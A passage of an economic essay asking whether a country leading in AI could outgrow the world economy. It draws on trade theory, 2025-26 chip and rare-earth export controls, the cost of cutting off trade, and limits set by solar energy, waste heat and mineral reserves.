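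Whether AI helps or hurts the leader's trading partners depends on which industries it improves. If AI made every American industry ten times as productive, the United States would still be relatively best at the same things, and Germany would gain from cheaper imports. But if AI helped most in industries where America had been weak, such as machine tools, American firms would compete directly with what Germany sells. In Samuelson's model, Germany could lose no more than it had gained from trade, so its economy would not collapse, but it would lose the benefit of having a fast-growing customer.

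### When the price effect fails

Both the σ formula and Acemoglu and Ventura's model assume that the leader makes more and more of the same products. If it added new products as fast as it grew, it would not have to sell more of any one of them, and its prices would not fall. Acemoglu and Ventura gave a reason why a country might not add products that fast. In an extended version of their model, each product needs one worker to run its production. As a country gets richer, wages rise in step with income, so launching another product costs more and the number of products stays the same.

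AI that could do this worker's job would remove the obstacle, because the cost of launching a product would no longer rise with wages. The leader could then extend its range as it grew. A footnote in the paper considers a milder case, in which the cost rises with wages but less than proportionally. The leader's prices would still fall, though by less, and world growth would speed up and eventually become infinite. The paper excludes this case to keep growth steady, but it may well be the more realistic one for an automated economy.

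Partners also lose the protection of prices if the leader can make everything they sell. σ then becomes very large, because buyers will not pay more for a foreign product than for an identical one from the leader. This seems more likely for factory goods than for copper or land. σ could therefore rise over time. If so, partners would do well while the leader still needs their goods, then lose that income once it has replacements.

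The third condition is that the leader trades enough. The return on its capital depends on p^τ. If its export prices halve, the return falls by 19% when exports are 30% of income, but by only 3% when they are 5% (own calculation). Export prices would barely affect the return in an economy that builds its own robots from its own materials.

### German factories and American AI

Davidson gives a more concrete reason to expect the gains to spread. Suppose American companies develop AGI first. They would have a huge supply of cognitive work to sell, but it would be worth little without physical labor, factories, machines and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. The companies would therefore earn the most from AGI by selling it abroad. In his example, American AI systems tell workers in Germany how to use their existing factories to build better products, including robots.

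The robots are then in Germany, where they help build the next generation of robots. Davidson thinks this pattern would continue, so most manufacturing after AGI would take place outside the United States even if America had a big lead in AI. If the American government banned the sales, Chinese companies might sell to those customers instead.

The argument fits the σ formula with σ below 1, meaning that thinking and physical production are poor substitutes. An enormous increase in the supply of thinking then makes it cheap, and most of the value goes to whoever owns the factories. This requires American companies to compete on price, because a single company with no rivals could charge much more. Forethought makes the same distinction, suggesting that a monopolist might take most of the gains from trade, while competing sellers might leave most of them to the German firms.

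Suppose a German factory produces €100 million worth of goods a year, and would produce €300 million with American AI that costs €10 million to run. If several companies offer similar AI, competition pushes the price down towards €10 million, and the factory keeps about €190 million of the €200 million gain. A monopolist could charge almost the whole €200 million.

Davidson is right that the manufacturing would take place in Germany either way, but most of the measured output can still be in another country. GDP counts only the value added in a country, so German GDP excludes what Germany pays for imported AI. German GDP rises by €190 million under competition but hardly rises under monopoly. In the monopoly case, the €200 million appears in American GDP as an export of services, assuming the company supplies the AI from the United States.

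If the same thing happened in every industry and country, and world output tripled, the American share would rise from 25% to 27.5% with competing AI companies and to 75% with a monopolist (own calculation). Monopoly pricing could therefore raise the American share above half without any factories relocating. Reaching 99% would be harder, because the rest of the world would keep its original output. AI would have to raise world output 75-fold, and the monopolist would have to take the entire gain.

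Such a monopoly would be hard to maintain. Customers would never pay more than the best AI's advantage over the next best is worth to them, and Chinese models are only months behind American ones. A seller would also have to know what each customer could afford. The monopoly reply is strongest if a software intelligence explosion makes the leader's AI much better than any other. Kokotajlo's argument about slow copying depends on the same condition.

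Davidson's claim that the pattern would sustain itself is less convincing. The distribution of robots across countries stays the same only if they multiply equally fast everywhere. If differences in permits, electricity or investment made robots double every year in the United States but every two years in Germany, the ratio of American to German robots would rise 32-fold in ten years (own calculation). Existing factories give other countries a head start in physical production, but after a few doublings today's factories could be a small part of the total.

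Foreign firms also have to use the AI. *AI's Economic Winners*, an analysis from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the countries leading in AI development will not necessarily gain the most from it, because adoption is fairly independent of invention. It cites a Microsoft report that ranks the United States 24th in the share of people using generative AI, well behind the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. But in a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, only 7% said they used AI significantly, and 27% did not use it at all.

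### Where the gains went in 2025 and 2026

So far the AI boom has consisted mostly of building data centres, and much of the benefit has gone to the economies that sell the equipment. The IMF expects Taiwan's economy to grow by 10.7% in 2026, after 8.8% in 2025, according to IANS's *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026). A year earlier, the IMF had forecast 3.7% for 2025 and 2.1% for 2026, as Taiwan News reported. South Korea's growth should rise from 1.1% to 3.3%, with demand for its chips outweighing higher energy costs.

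Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026) reports that the four top exporters of AI hardware, South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand, beat the IMF's growth forecasts for the first quarter of 2026 by an average of 4.4 percentage points. The rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points. The IMF had projected that South Korea would grow at an annual rate of 1.8%, and it grew at 7.5%.

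Growth in the United States, which leads in AI, is much slower. The IMF forecasts 2.3% for both 2026 and 2027, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, compared with 3.1% for the world in 2026. At that pace, the American share of world output at purchasing power parity would fall by about 0.1 percentage points in 2026 (own calculation). Taiwan's lead over world growth is 7.6 points, compared with the roughly 5 points China sustained after 2000, but the IMF expects Taiwanese growth to drop to 4.3% in 2027.

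The gains are so concentrated because Taiwan and South Korea supply 62% of net trade in AI computing hardware, while the United States and China account for more than 75% of net imports. Trade in this hardware has risen steeply as a share of world GDP, and the IMF attributes the rise more to higher prices than to larger volumes. The two countries competing to lead in AI have bid up the price of a scarce good that a few partners sell. This is the demand for partners' goods that Acemoglu and Ventura describe, and it has come before any large increase in cheap exports from the leader. Because real GDP leaves out changes in export and import prices, the growth figures probably understate how much Taiwan and South Korea have gained.

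Countries with nothing scarce to sell to the AI industry have gained little. The IMF says energy importers with few links to the technology supply chain face the hardest combination of costlier imports and weaker incomes, although the war in the Middle East caused much of this. India is an exception, with growth that comes mainly from domestic demand and services.

The boom's overall effect on growth is still modest. The IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, said it could add 0.5 to 1 percentage point to growth in Asia's advanced economies and 0.2 to 0.8 points in its emerging ones (trend.at, *IWF-Chefin*, 2026). In an interview, the IMF economist Deniz Igan discussed three scenarios (葛, *专访IMF研究部世界经济主管*, 2026). If AI brings large gains, world GDP in 2029 is 0.6% higher than the IMF otherwise expects. If Asian suppliers cannot keep up, hardware prices jump, the gain shrinks to 0.2%, and American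 inflation rises by 0.4 points because imports cost more. If investors lose faith in AI, GDP is 1.8% lower in America and 1.7% lower in Asia.

None of these scenarios involves AI doing most of the world's work, so they offer little evidence about who would gain if it did. Taiwan and South Korea are earning money from the construction of data centres, whereas Davidson's German firms would earn it from using the AI that runs in them. The chip exporters' gains are good evidence that a leader's spending enriches the owners of whatever it cannot yet make itself, but those gains would last only as long as the leader had to keep buying.

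## A leader cut off from foreign chips, machines and minerals

The United States buys most of its AI hardware abroad, so its suppliers could interrupt the AI boom as well as profit from it. A leader that stopped trading in order to outgrow the world would also lose those supplies and have to make the goods itself. Davidson concludes in his essay that a leader with more than half of world output could withstand the loss. Whether he is right depends on how much the leader would lose, whether others would lose as much, and how long it would take to replace the missing goods.

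### Where the critical inputs come from

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, counting the chips China makes itself.

Almost none of the leading chips are made there. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest circuit patterns and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The think tank CFR estimates that Japan produces about 90% of the light-sensitive chemicals used in this printing. Most of the fast memory that sits beside AI chips comes from South Korea. The only market shares I found for it are in an anonymous online chart, *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*, which puts SK Hynix at around 60% and Samsung at about 22%.

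China's strength is in minerals. It refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, which are metals used in powerful magnets and chip-making, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). It also produces nearly all primary gallium, another metal used in chips.

The suppliers also depend on the United States. American companies design most AI chips and make much of the design software and factory equipment. China sells a lot of hardware to American data centres. *Why US midterm sweep could cost China's AI exports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports Bloomberg Economics' view that China could lose more economically from a slower American build-out than it would gain strategically.

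### American controls on chips

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment since October 2022. In December 2024 it banned exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and blacklisted 140 Chinese semiconductor companies. The Star's *Chip war* (2024) reported that China's chip imports rose before the new limits.

Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre that will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That threshold is equivalent to only about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips (own calculation). The rule also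 requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. In the first half of 2026 it had 34%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, which made up for about half of Nvidia's decrease (own calculation). Some of the shift was China's own choice, since Beijing was encouraging companies to buy domestic chips by the time Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, as the Associated Press reported in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026).

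Chip counts overstate how well the substitution worked, because Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Smuggling has filled part of the gap. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

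The controls seem to have held back China's computing power much more than its models, which are only months behind American ones. But China was following the United States, and Forethought notes that the developers of China's DeepSeek-R1 copied and improved on American training techniques. A leader under embargo could smuggle chips too, but it would have nobody ahead of it to copy.

### Chinese controls on minerals

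In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers use in magnets for electric cars and missiles. In October it added five more and extended the controls to goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. After a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, it paused the October measures for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause, but only until 10 January, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licence requirements are still in force.

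China has also suspended a 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the suspension has been extended to 27 January 2027. China still bans sales to the American military.

The April licences had a quick effect. According to Chinese customs figures, magnet exports in May 2025 were about three quarters lower than a year earlier. The European price of dysprosium roughly tripled within weeks, and Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week because it ran out of magnets. Substitution has been slow by comparison, and China still does more than 90% of the refining.

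A mineral's value is a poor guide to how much damage a shortage can do. A car contains only a few dollars' worth of dysprosium, but a factory cannot finish the car without the magnets that contain it. Chip factories are vulnerable in the same way. China supplies just over 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy, but about 90% of the rare earths they need (Ruberry, 2026, *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*).

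### Why standard trade models give a small loss

Economists' usual estimates of the cost of autarky, meaning an economy without foreign trade, depend on the value of imports. In *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?* (2012), Costas Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare showed that a wide class of trade models leads to the same formula:

loss from autarky = 1 − λ^(1/ε)

Here λ is the share of a country's spending that goes to its own goods, and ε, the trade elasticity, measures how readily buyers switch between home and foreign goods when prices change. In 2000 imports were about 7% of American spending, so λ was 0.93. If ε is 5, the loss is 1 − 0.93^(0.2), or 1.4% of real income, and if ε is 10, it is 0.7%.

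In the simplest of these models, ε is σ − 1, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between different countries' goods. Acemoglu and Ventura's σ of 2.6 would raise the loss to 4.4% (own calculation). Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare's later paper, *The US Gains from Trade* (2018), allows for many industries and puts the loss at 2 to 8% of GDP.

Autarky would cost an AI leader little by these figures, but only after workers and machines have had time to move into the industries that used to compete with imports. The figures also assume that the country could make every foreign good itself at a higher cost. The United States could do that with shoes, but it cannot currently make an EUV machine at any price.

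### What happens when an input is hard to replace

A different formula suits a single scarce input. Suppose the input accounts for a fraction a of production costs, and its supply falls to a fraction x of what it was. If σ is now the elasticity of substitution between this input and all the others, output falls to

(1 − a + a × x^(−(1−σ)/σ))^(−σ/(1−σ))

of its former level. The table shows the loss when a country loses three quarters of its supply (own calculations).

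| How easily other inputs can replace it (σ) | Loss if it is 3% of costs | Loss if it is 30% of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 28% |
| 1 (limit of the formula) | 4% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 47% |
| 0.2 | 42% | 66% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 71% |
| 0 (not at all) | 75% | 75% |

When σ is 1 or more, losing a small input does about as little damage as in the trade models, but when σ is close to zero, it can stop most of the economy, even if the input costs almost nothing. AI would probably move a leader from the middle column to the last one, because chips would make up a much larger share of its costs than they do today.

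σ rises over time as firms redesign their products and find other suppliers. The same embargo could therefore reduce a country's output by 42% in the first month but only 8% a few years later. The two methods give different estimates of the loss largely because they apply to different stages of this adjustment.

### Two countries that lost their trade or their gas

The United States came close to autarky in 1808. President Thomas Jefferson's embargo stopped American ships from trading abroad from December 1807 to March 1809. In *The Welfare Cost of Autarky* (2005), the economist Douglas Irwin used monthly prices to estimate that the embargo cost about 5% of a year's national income, when exports and shipping earnings were about 13% of national income. The trade formula gives the same loss if ε is about 2.7 (own calculation). The loss was limited partly because some trade continued and partly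 because Americans began to make more of the manufactured goods they had imported. They already knew how to make cloth and simple tools, so the case is reassuring about ordinary goods but has little bearing on machines that only one company can build.

Germany's loss of Russian gas is a better test, because many people thought gas was irreplaceable. Russia had supplied about 55% of Germany's gas. In March 2022 Rüdiger Bachmann, David Baqaee and colleagues estimated in *What if?* that a sudden cutoff would reduce German GDP by 0.5 to 3%. But the economist Tom Krebs thought the loss could reach 12%, and the head of the chemical company BASF warned that an embargo could destroy the whole economy.

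Russia cut deliveries from June 2022 and stopped the main pipeline at the end of August. Germany's GDP still grew by more than 1% that year, and fell by less than 1% in 2023. Households and companies used about a fifth less gas, and output in energy-intensive industries fell by about a fifth. Imports replaced some of the lost output. The more optimistic forecast was much closer, though Germany had the summer to fill its storage and then a mild winter.

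This is good evidence that people overestimate how rigid an economy is. But Germany mostly replaced Russian gas with gas from Norway and elsewhere, and EUV machines have no alternative supplier. An AI leader facing a united embargo would have to make the embargoed goods itself or develop substitutes, which takes much longer than switching suppliers.

### If the leader loses more than its rivals

Davidson imagines that the United States produces more than half of world output and then suddenly stops trading. Every country's output might fall to a third of its previous level. The American share would be unchanged, and the United States could still outgrow the rest. In the table above, losses that large occur only when the missing input is very hard to replace, so his example already assumes that autarky does severe damage.

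The weak assumption is that the leader's output and everyone else's fall by the same factor. If the leader's output falls by a factor F and everyone else's by a factor G, the ratio of the leader's output to everyone else's is multiplied by G/F. A leader with 60% of world output starts with a ratio of 1.5. If its output fell threefold and the others' fell twofold, the ratio would drop to 1, leaving the leader with half of world output. If its output fell threefold and the others' didn't fall at all, it would need to start with 75% to avoid dropping below half (own calculations).

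The smaller side may lose more from a cutoff because the same trade is a larger share of its spending. Suppose the leader produces 60 and the rest of the world 40, and each sells 6 to the other. Imports are 10% of the leader's spending but 15% of the others'. With ε at 5, the trade formula gives a loss of 2.1% for the leader and 3.2% for the rest (own calculation). For goods with a single maker, however, the loss depends on which side the maker is on. If ASML, TSMC and the Korean memory makers were all outside the leader's bloc, a large domestic market would not help the leader much.

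Whether a crisis over Taiwan would hurt China or the United States more depends on the measure. Epoch AI traced chips through the economy using tables of what each industry buys from the others, and found China 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. But *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war would probably destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry and disrupt China's own chip production less. Both could be true, since China's GDP could fall further because its factories put imported chips into many products, while the United States could lose more of its supply of new AI chips. The supply of AI chips probably matters more than the fall in GDP for which country grows faster afterwards.

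### How long rebuilding would take

After a threefold fall, output must double 1.6 times to recover. This takes 48 years if output doubles every 30 years, as it has recently, but 19 months if it doubles every year and 11 days if it doubles every week (own calculations). Davidson thinks a leader might accept the loss, since a few weeks of slower growth would matter little compared with economic dominance.

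This assumes that the leader can keep growing at the new rate without the goods it used to import. If those goods are chips and lithography machines, it has lost the inputs that made that rate possible. The next table shows how long a leader's output could stay flat before it fell below half of the world total, if the rest of the world kept growing (own calculations).

| Leader's share before the break | Others' output doubles every 30 years | Others' output doubles every year |
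|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.7 years | 3 weeks |
| 60% | 17.5 years | 7 months |
| 75% | 48 years | 19 months |
| 90% | 95 years | 3.2 years |

Fast growth therefore helps the leader only if it also speeds up rebuilding. The best current example of rebuilding, chip manufacturing in the United States, is slow. The United States began offering TSMC incentives to build factories in Arizona in 2020, and TSMC's planned investment has since reached $165 billion. CFR still expects the American share of leading-edge chip manufacturing to be only about 28% by 2032. In an economy that doubles every 30 years, those twelve years are 0.4 of the doubling time. If AI sped up construction by the same factor as growth, the same progress would take about five months in an economy that doubled every year, which is less than the seven months available to a leader with 60%.

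So far, though, demand for chips has sped up far more than the construction of chip factories. The world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI, doubling about every seven months. A country that lost access to new chips would keep the ones it had, and its output might hardly fall at first. But if the United States received no more chips while world capacity kept growing at this rate, its share of the total would fall from 72% to below half in under four months. If it could make 28% of the new capacity at home, the fall would take seven months (own calculations). The decline would probably be slower than this, because the rest of the world would struggle to keep up that growth without American chip designs and customers.

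### Could advanced AI replace ASML?

A leader with much better AI might not need years. Kokotajlo thinks the only company with superintelligence could get around ASML if ASML refused to cooperate. It could steal ASML's data, buy ASML or bribe its engineers to leave. It could also pay ASML's suppliers enough to sell to it instead, and build its own machines in less than six months. He thinks ASML is the hardest case, and expects suppliers of robots and raw materials to have much less power because there are more of them.

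Davidson agrees that ASML is among the hardest cases but expects many other steps in chip production to have monopolies as strong as TSMC's. He doubts that hacking would work, because these companies already guard against it and keep important knowledge on offline computers or in employees' heads. Going directly to ASML's suppliers would also be slow, since ASML built up its factories from many years of the suppliers' output. Even a far more efficient newcomer would need months to accumulate the parts.

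Those months matter because ASML could spend them working with the leader's closest rival. Davidson thinks Kokotajlo's strongest argument is that the leader might sabotage every rival's AI for years, which would leave ASML with no alternative partner. Such sabotage would fall outside the original question, which was whether a country could outgrow the world by peaceful means.

I find Davidson more convincing on timing. Better AI could greatly shorten the design work, but an EUV machine also needs thousands of precise parts, and chipmakers have to test each step before a factory works reliably. Kokotajlo's six months would require nearly all of this to speed up at once. Their dispute is also about a company acting alone, but a government could seize machines already on its territory, and the United States could use the American components in ASML's machines to pressure the company. China has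 much less influence over ASML, so if China led, it would probably have to build its own machines.

### Gradual decoupling

Davidson thinks a leader would be more likely to reduce its trade gradually. Its output would never fall, but it would grow more slowly than with open trade.

This would be cheaper than a sudden break, and governments are already taking small steps toward it. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026), self-sufficiency in the American chip industry is unrealistic, but second suppliers, mineral reserves and some new factories could greatly reduce China's leverage. Even a modest stockpile would help a fast-growing leader, because a year's supply at the old rate of use might cover the time needed to open a new refinery, though it would last less than a year if the economy doubled in the meantime.

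But partners can see gradual decoupling coming. China responded to American chip controls by promoting Huawei and restricting rare earth exports, and countries that expected a leader to leave them behind could likewise restrict whatever it still needed from them. They would gain most by acting early, while the leader still depended on them. The leader would then have to hide its intentions or offer suppliers a large enough share of the gains to keep them selling, and giving up a large share would slow its own rise.

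## Energy, land and minerals inside one country's borders

A leader that learned to make everything it used to import would still depend on the energy, land and ore inside its borders. Energy is the best place to start, because every physical process uses it and a country with plenty of it can use lower-grade ores.

### Covering a country with solar panels

The United States has about 9.15 million square kilometres of land, or 6% of the world's total. Suppose each square metre receives 200 watts of sunlight, averaged over day, night and the seasons, and solar panels turn 20% of it into electricity. Covering the whole country would then yield

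9.15 trillion m² × 200 W/m² × 0.2 = 366 trillion watts, or 366 terawatts (TW)

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) uses a figure for world energy consumption equivalent to an average of 20.5 TW. The panels would supply about 18 times as much, or roughly 120 times the 3 TW that the United States uses now (own calculations). *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, from a series of posts on how fast an automated economy could grow, estimates that all the world's land could yield about 6,000 TW. The American share of that is almost the same as the panels' 366 TW.

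The figure for sunlight is slightly high. Alaska makes up about a sixth of the country's land and gets much less sunlight than the rest, so the national average may be nearer 180 watts per square metre, which would give about 330 TW. The 20% efficiency is typical of panels on sale today, and better cells could reach 30%, raising the total to about 550 TW. Complete coverage is the least realistic assumption, since the country also needs farms, cities and forests. Panels on a tenth of the land would yield 37 TW, still 12 times present American energy use. Electricity also does more useful work than the same amount of energy in fuel, because engines and power stations lose much of the fuel's energy as heat.

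The table repeats the calculation for other countries, using rounded figures for land and present energy use (own calculations).

| Country | Land (million km²) | Share of world land | Solar yield (TW) | Yield relative to the country's present energy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.15 | 6.1% | 366 | 120 times |
| China | 9.33 | 6.3% | 373 | 75 times |
| Russia | 16.4 | 11.0% | 656 | 650 times |
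| Israel | 0.022 | 0.01% | 0.9 | 30 times |

The estimate of Russia's yield is too high because so much of the country is far north. Assuming 120 watts of sunlight per square metre lowers it to about 390 TW, close to the American and Chinese figures. Sunlight on Israel's own land could supply only about 4% of the energy the world uses now. Israel could not outgrow the world on that energy alone, though Kokotajlo thought that even Israel might do so from a six-month lead.

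A fast-growing country could fill its land quite soon. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* uses American data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow with present production methods. Such an economy could double in about 1.2 years if it reinvested everything, or in about 2.2 years if people consumed part of the output. The United States would reach its solar ceiling after growing 120-fold, which is about seven doublings and would take 8 to 15 years at those rates (own calculation).

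Building solar panels need not slow growth. Today's panels take about a year to produce the energy used to make them, but Part 4 estimates that a thin, short-lived design could repay its energy in about ten days, including storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission. With factories and delays included, such a power system could double in 16 days. The estimate depends on plentiful robot labour and on cells that manufacturers do not yet make at scale.

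### Electricity for data centres in 2026

Current electricity shortages have little to do with territory. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). That is an average of 55 gigawatts, less than 0.3% of world energy use (own calculation). The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, reported in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) that bottlenecks tightened even as use rose.

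In November 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The agency expects slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging to limit growth. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, planned data centres would need far more power than the local grids can supply.

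At 40 watts per square metre, solar panels could generate the extra electricity on about 1,470 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Greater London (own calculation). Land therefore does not limit data centres. For the next several years, approving and building power lines quickly will probably give a country a bigger advantage than having more territory.

### Nuclear power and waste heat

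Nuclear power does not depend on sunlight. Fission splits heavy atoms such as uranium, and fusion joins light ones, though nobody yet generates commercial power from fusion. But nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space.

Balbi and Lingam describe the limit with a simple energy balance, in which the heat entering the Earth's surface equals the heat leaving it:

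S(1−A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

S is the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere, about 1,361 watts per square metre, and A is the fraction of it the planet reflects, about 0.3. The 4 appears because a sphere has four times the area of the disc that catches the sunlight. Q is waste heat averaged over the Earth's whole surface, T is the surface temperature in kelvin, σ is a physical constant, and τ describes how easily heat escapes through the atmosphere. Extra heat warms the surface until it radiates enough to restore the balance.

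Without Q, the left side is about 238 watts per square metre. Dividing the equation with waste heat by the equation without it gives

new temperature / old temperature = (1 + Q/238)^(1/4)

The Earth's average temperature is about 288 kelvin, or 15°C. Waste heat of 3.3 watts per square metre would raise it by about 1°C. The next table converts this into power (own calculations).

| Warming from waste heat | Watts per square metre | Total power (TW) | Relative to world energy use now | Relative to American energy use now |
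|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 3.3 | 1,700 | 83 times | 570 times |
| 3°C | 10.1 | 5,100 | 250 times | 1,700 times |
| 10°C | 34.8 | 17,800 | 870 times | 5,900 times |

Waste heat is now about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added. Balbi and Lingam calculate that if energy use kept growing by about 1% a year, an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. At 30% a year, the same total growth would take less than 40 years (own calculation). The model may underestimate warming, which would make the actual ceilings lower than those in the table. When Balbi and Lingam tested it on heavily industrialised regions, it gave 0.36°C of warming, while a detailed climate simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54°C.

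Solar panels add heat too, because they are usually darker than the ground they cover. If the ground reflects 30% of sunlight and the panels reflect 10%, panels that are 20% efficient add about one unit of heat for each unit of electricity they produce. A typical nuclear plant releases about three units, including the heat from using the electricity. Covering the United States with panels would warm the planet by about 0.2°C, while generating the same electricity with nuclear plants would warm it by about 0.6°C (own calculations).

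The whole planet shares the heat limit, because winds and ocean currents carry heat across borders. If American reactors released 1,700 TW, India would get warmer too, and any heat that India released would warm both countries further. A leading country could use most of the tolerable amount before others had the chance, though the others would have good reason to object. People could also raise the limit by making the Earth absorb less sunlight, for example by adding reflective particles to the upper atmosphere. Absorbing 1% less would offset about 1,200 TW (own calculation).

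A country's land area still matters for nuclear power, because heat does not spread instantly. If the United States released 1,700 TW of heat on its own land, that would be about 185 watts per square metre, almost as much as the sunlight reaching the ground. If Israel produced as much energy as the whole world does now, it would release about 950 watts per square metre (own calculations). A small country would have to send most of its waste heat into the sea or put its reactors at sea.

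### Reserves, and what the crust contains

Figures for a country's minerals usually cover its reserves, which the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains* describes as mining companies' working inventory. Reserves include only what companies have found and can extract profitably, so they change with prices, technology and exploration.

The table's reserve figures for copper, lithium and rare earths come from three US Geological Survey (USGS) summaries: *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), *Lithium* (Jaskula, 2026) and *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026). The uranium figures, from the World Nuclear Association's *Supply of Uranium*, are for 2023 and use a broader definition, which covers known and inferred deposits that companies could mine for up to $130 a kilogram.

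| Million tonnes | United States | China | Russia | Largest holder | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 47 | 41 | 80 | Chile, 180 | 980 |
| Lithium | 4.4 | 4.6 | Not listed | Chile, 9.2 | 37 |
| Rare earths (as oxides) | 1.9 | 44 | 3.8 | China, 44 | More than 85 |
| Uranium | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.48 | Australia, 1.67 | 5.9 |

The United States has about 5% of the world's copper reserves, 12% of its lithium and no more than about 2% of its rare earths. China is better placed to supply itself. In 2023 it produced 74 of the 77 minerals that the USGS tracks and was the largest producer of 39, according to the agency's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries*.

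Even so, reserves are a poor guide to how much a country could eventually mine. The USGS estimate of world lithium reserves rose from 30 million tonnes in its 2025 edition to 37 million in its 2026 edition. The United States has 30 million tonnes of lithium in measured and indicated deposits, nearly seven times its reserves. The world has about 1.5 billion tonnes of copper in identified deposits and perhaps 3.5 billion more in undiscovered ones.

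Average continental rock contains 2.8 grams of uranium per tonne, so the top kilometre of crust under the United States holds about 69 billion tonnes, roughly a million times the figure in the table (own calculation). Most of it would be hard to use. Today's reactors have a capacity of about 400 gigawatts and need 67,000 tonnes of uranium a year. At that rate, 366 TW of nuclear capacity would use up the table's world total of uranium in about five weeks. To fuel it from ordinary rock, the country would have to process around 22 trillion tonnes of rock a year (own calculations). Breeder reactors, which turn more of the uranium into usable fuel, could greatly reduce this amount. The World Nuclear Association also suggests that seawater could become a vast source of uranium at about ten times the current price.

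Copper becomes harder to mine as ores get poorer. As a rule, halving an ore's metal content doubles the rock that miners must process for each tonne of metal. Part 1 estimates that if the world economy grew tenfold, the equipment needed to mine each tonne of copper would increase about 3.3-fold. In ores with less than roughly 0.1% copper, the metal no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

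A country relying on its own mines would reach poor ores sooner than the world as a whole. American copper reserves equal about 21 years of present American consumption, or two years if consumption rose tenfold. Generating 366 TW with even Part 4's lightweight solar design would take about 320 million tonnes of copper, seven times American reserves (own calculations). But aluminium, which makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, can replace copper in most wiring. Part 1 finds that a two- to threefold rise in the cost of mining metals would lower the maximum growth rate by only about 3%.

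Mineral scarcity therefore seems more likely to raise costs than to cap output, as long as a country has time to develop substitutes and enough energy to extract minerals from low-grade ores. Rare earths could be the hardest problem in the short run. They are fairly common in the crust but seldom concentrated enough to mine, and substitutes usually work less well.

### How far output can rise per unit of energy

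In the earlier calculations from Davidson's model, a leader that started at 1.25 times its rival's size had to grow between 392-fold and 39 million-fold to reach 99 times its rival's size, depending on the feedback exponent b. Solar power from American land allows about 120-fold growth if output per unit of energy stays the same. The table shows how much output per unit of energy would have to rise to make up the difference (own calculations).

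| Leader's size relative to its rival at the start | b = 1 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 3.2 times | 47 times | 320,000 times |
| 3 | No rise needed | 1.2 times | 71 times |

A threefold rise in output per unit of energy seems achievable. The American figure has roughly tripled since 1950, although part of the gain came from moving towards services and importing energy-intensive goods.

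Heavy industry has much less room to improve. According to Part 4, the best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows, and decades of engineering have hardly changed that ratio.

The energy efficiency of computing could improve much more. Part 1 uses an estimate that matching a human brain takes about one petaflop per second (a million billion calculations). A current server does 30 times as much and draws about 12 kilowatts, or 400 watts per artificial brain (own calculation). A real brain uses about 20 watts, so a 20-fold gain is physically possible if the estimate is right, but plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000.

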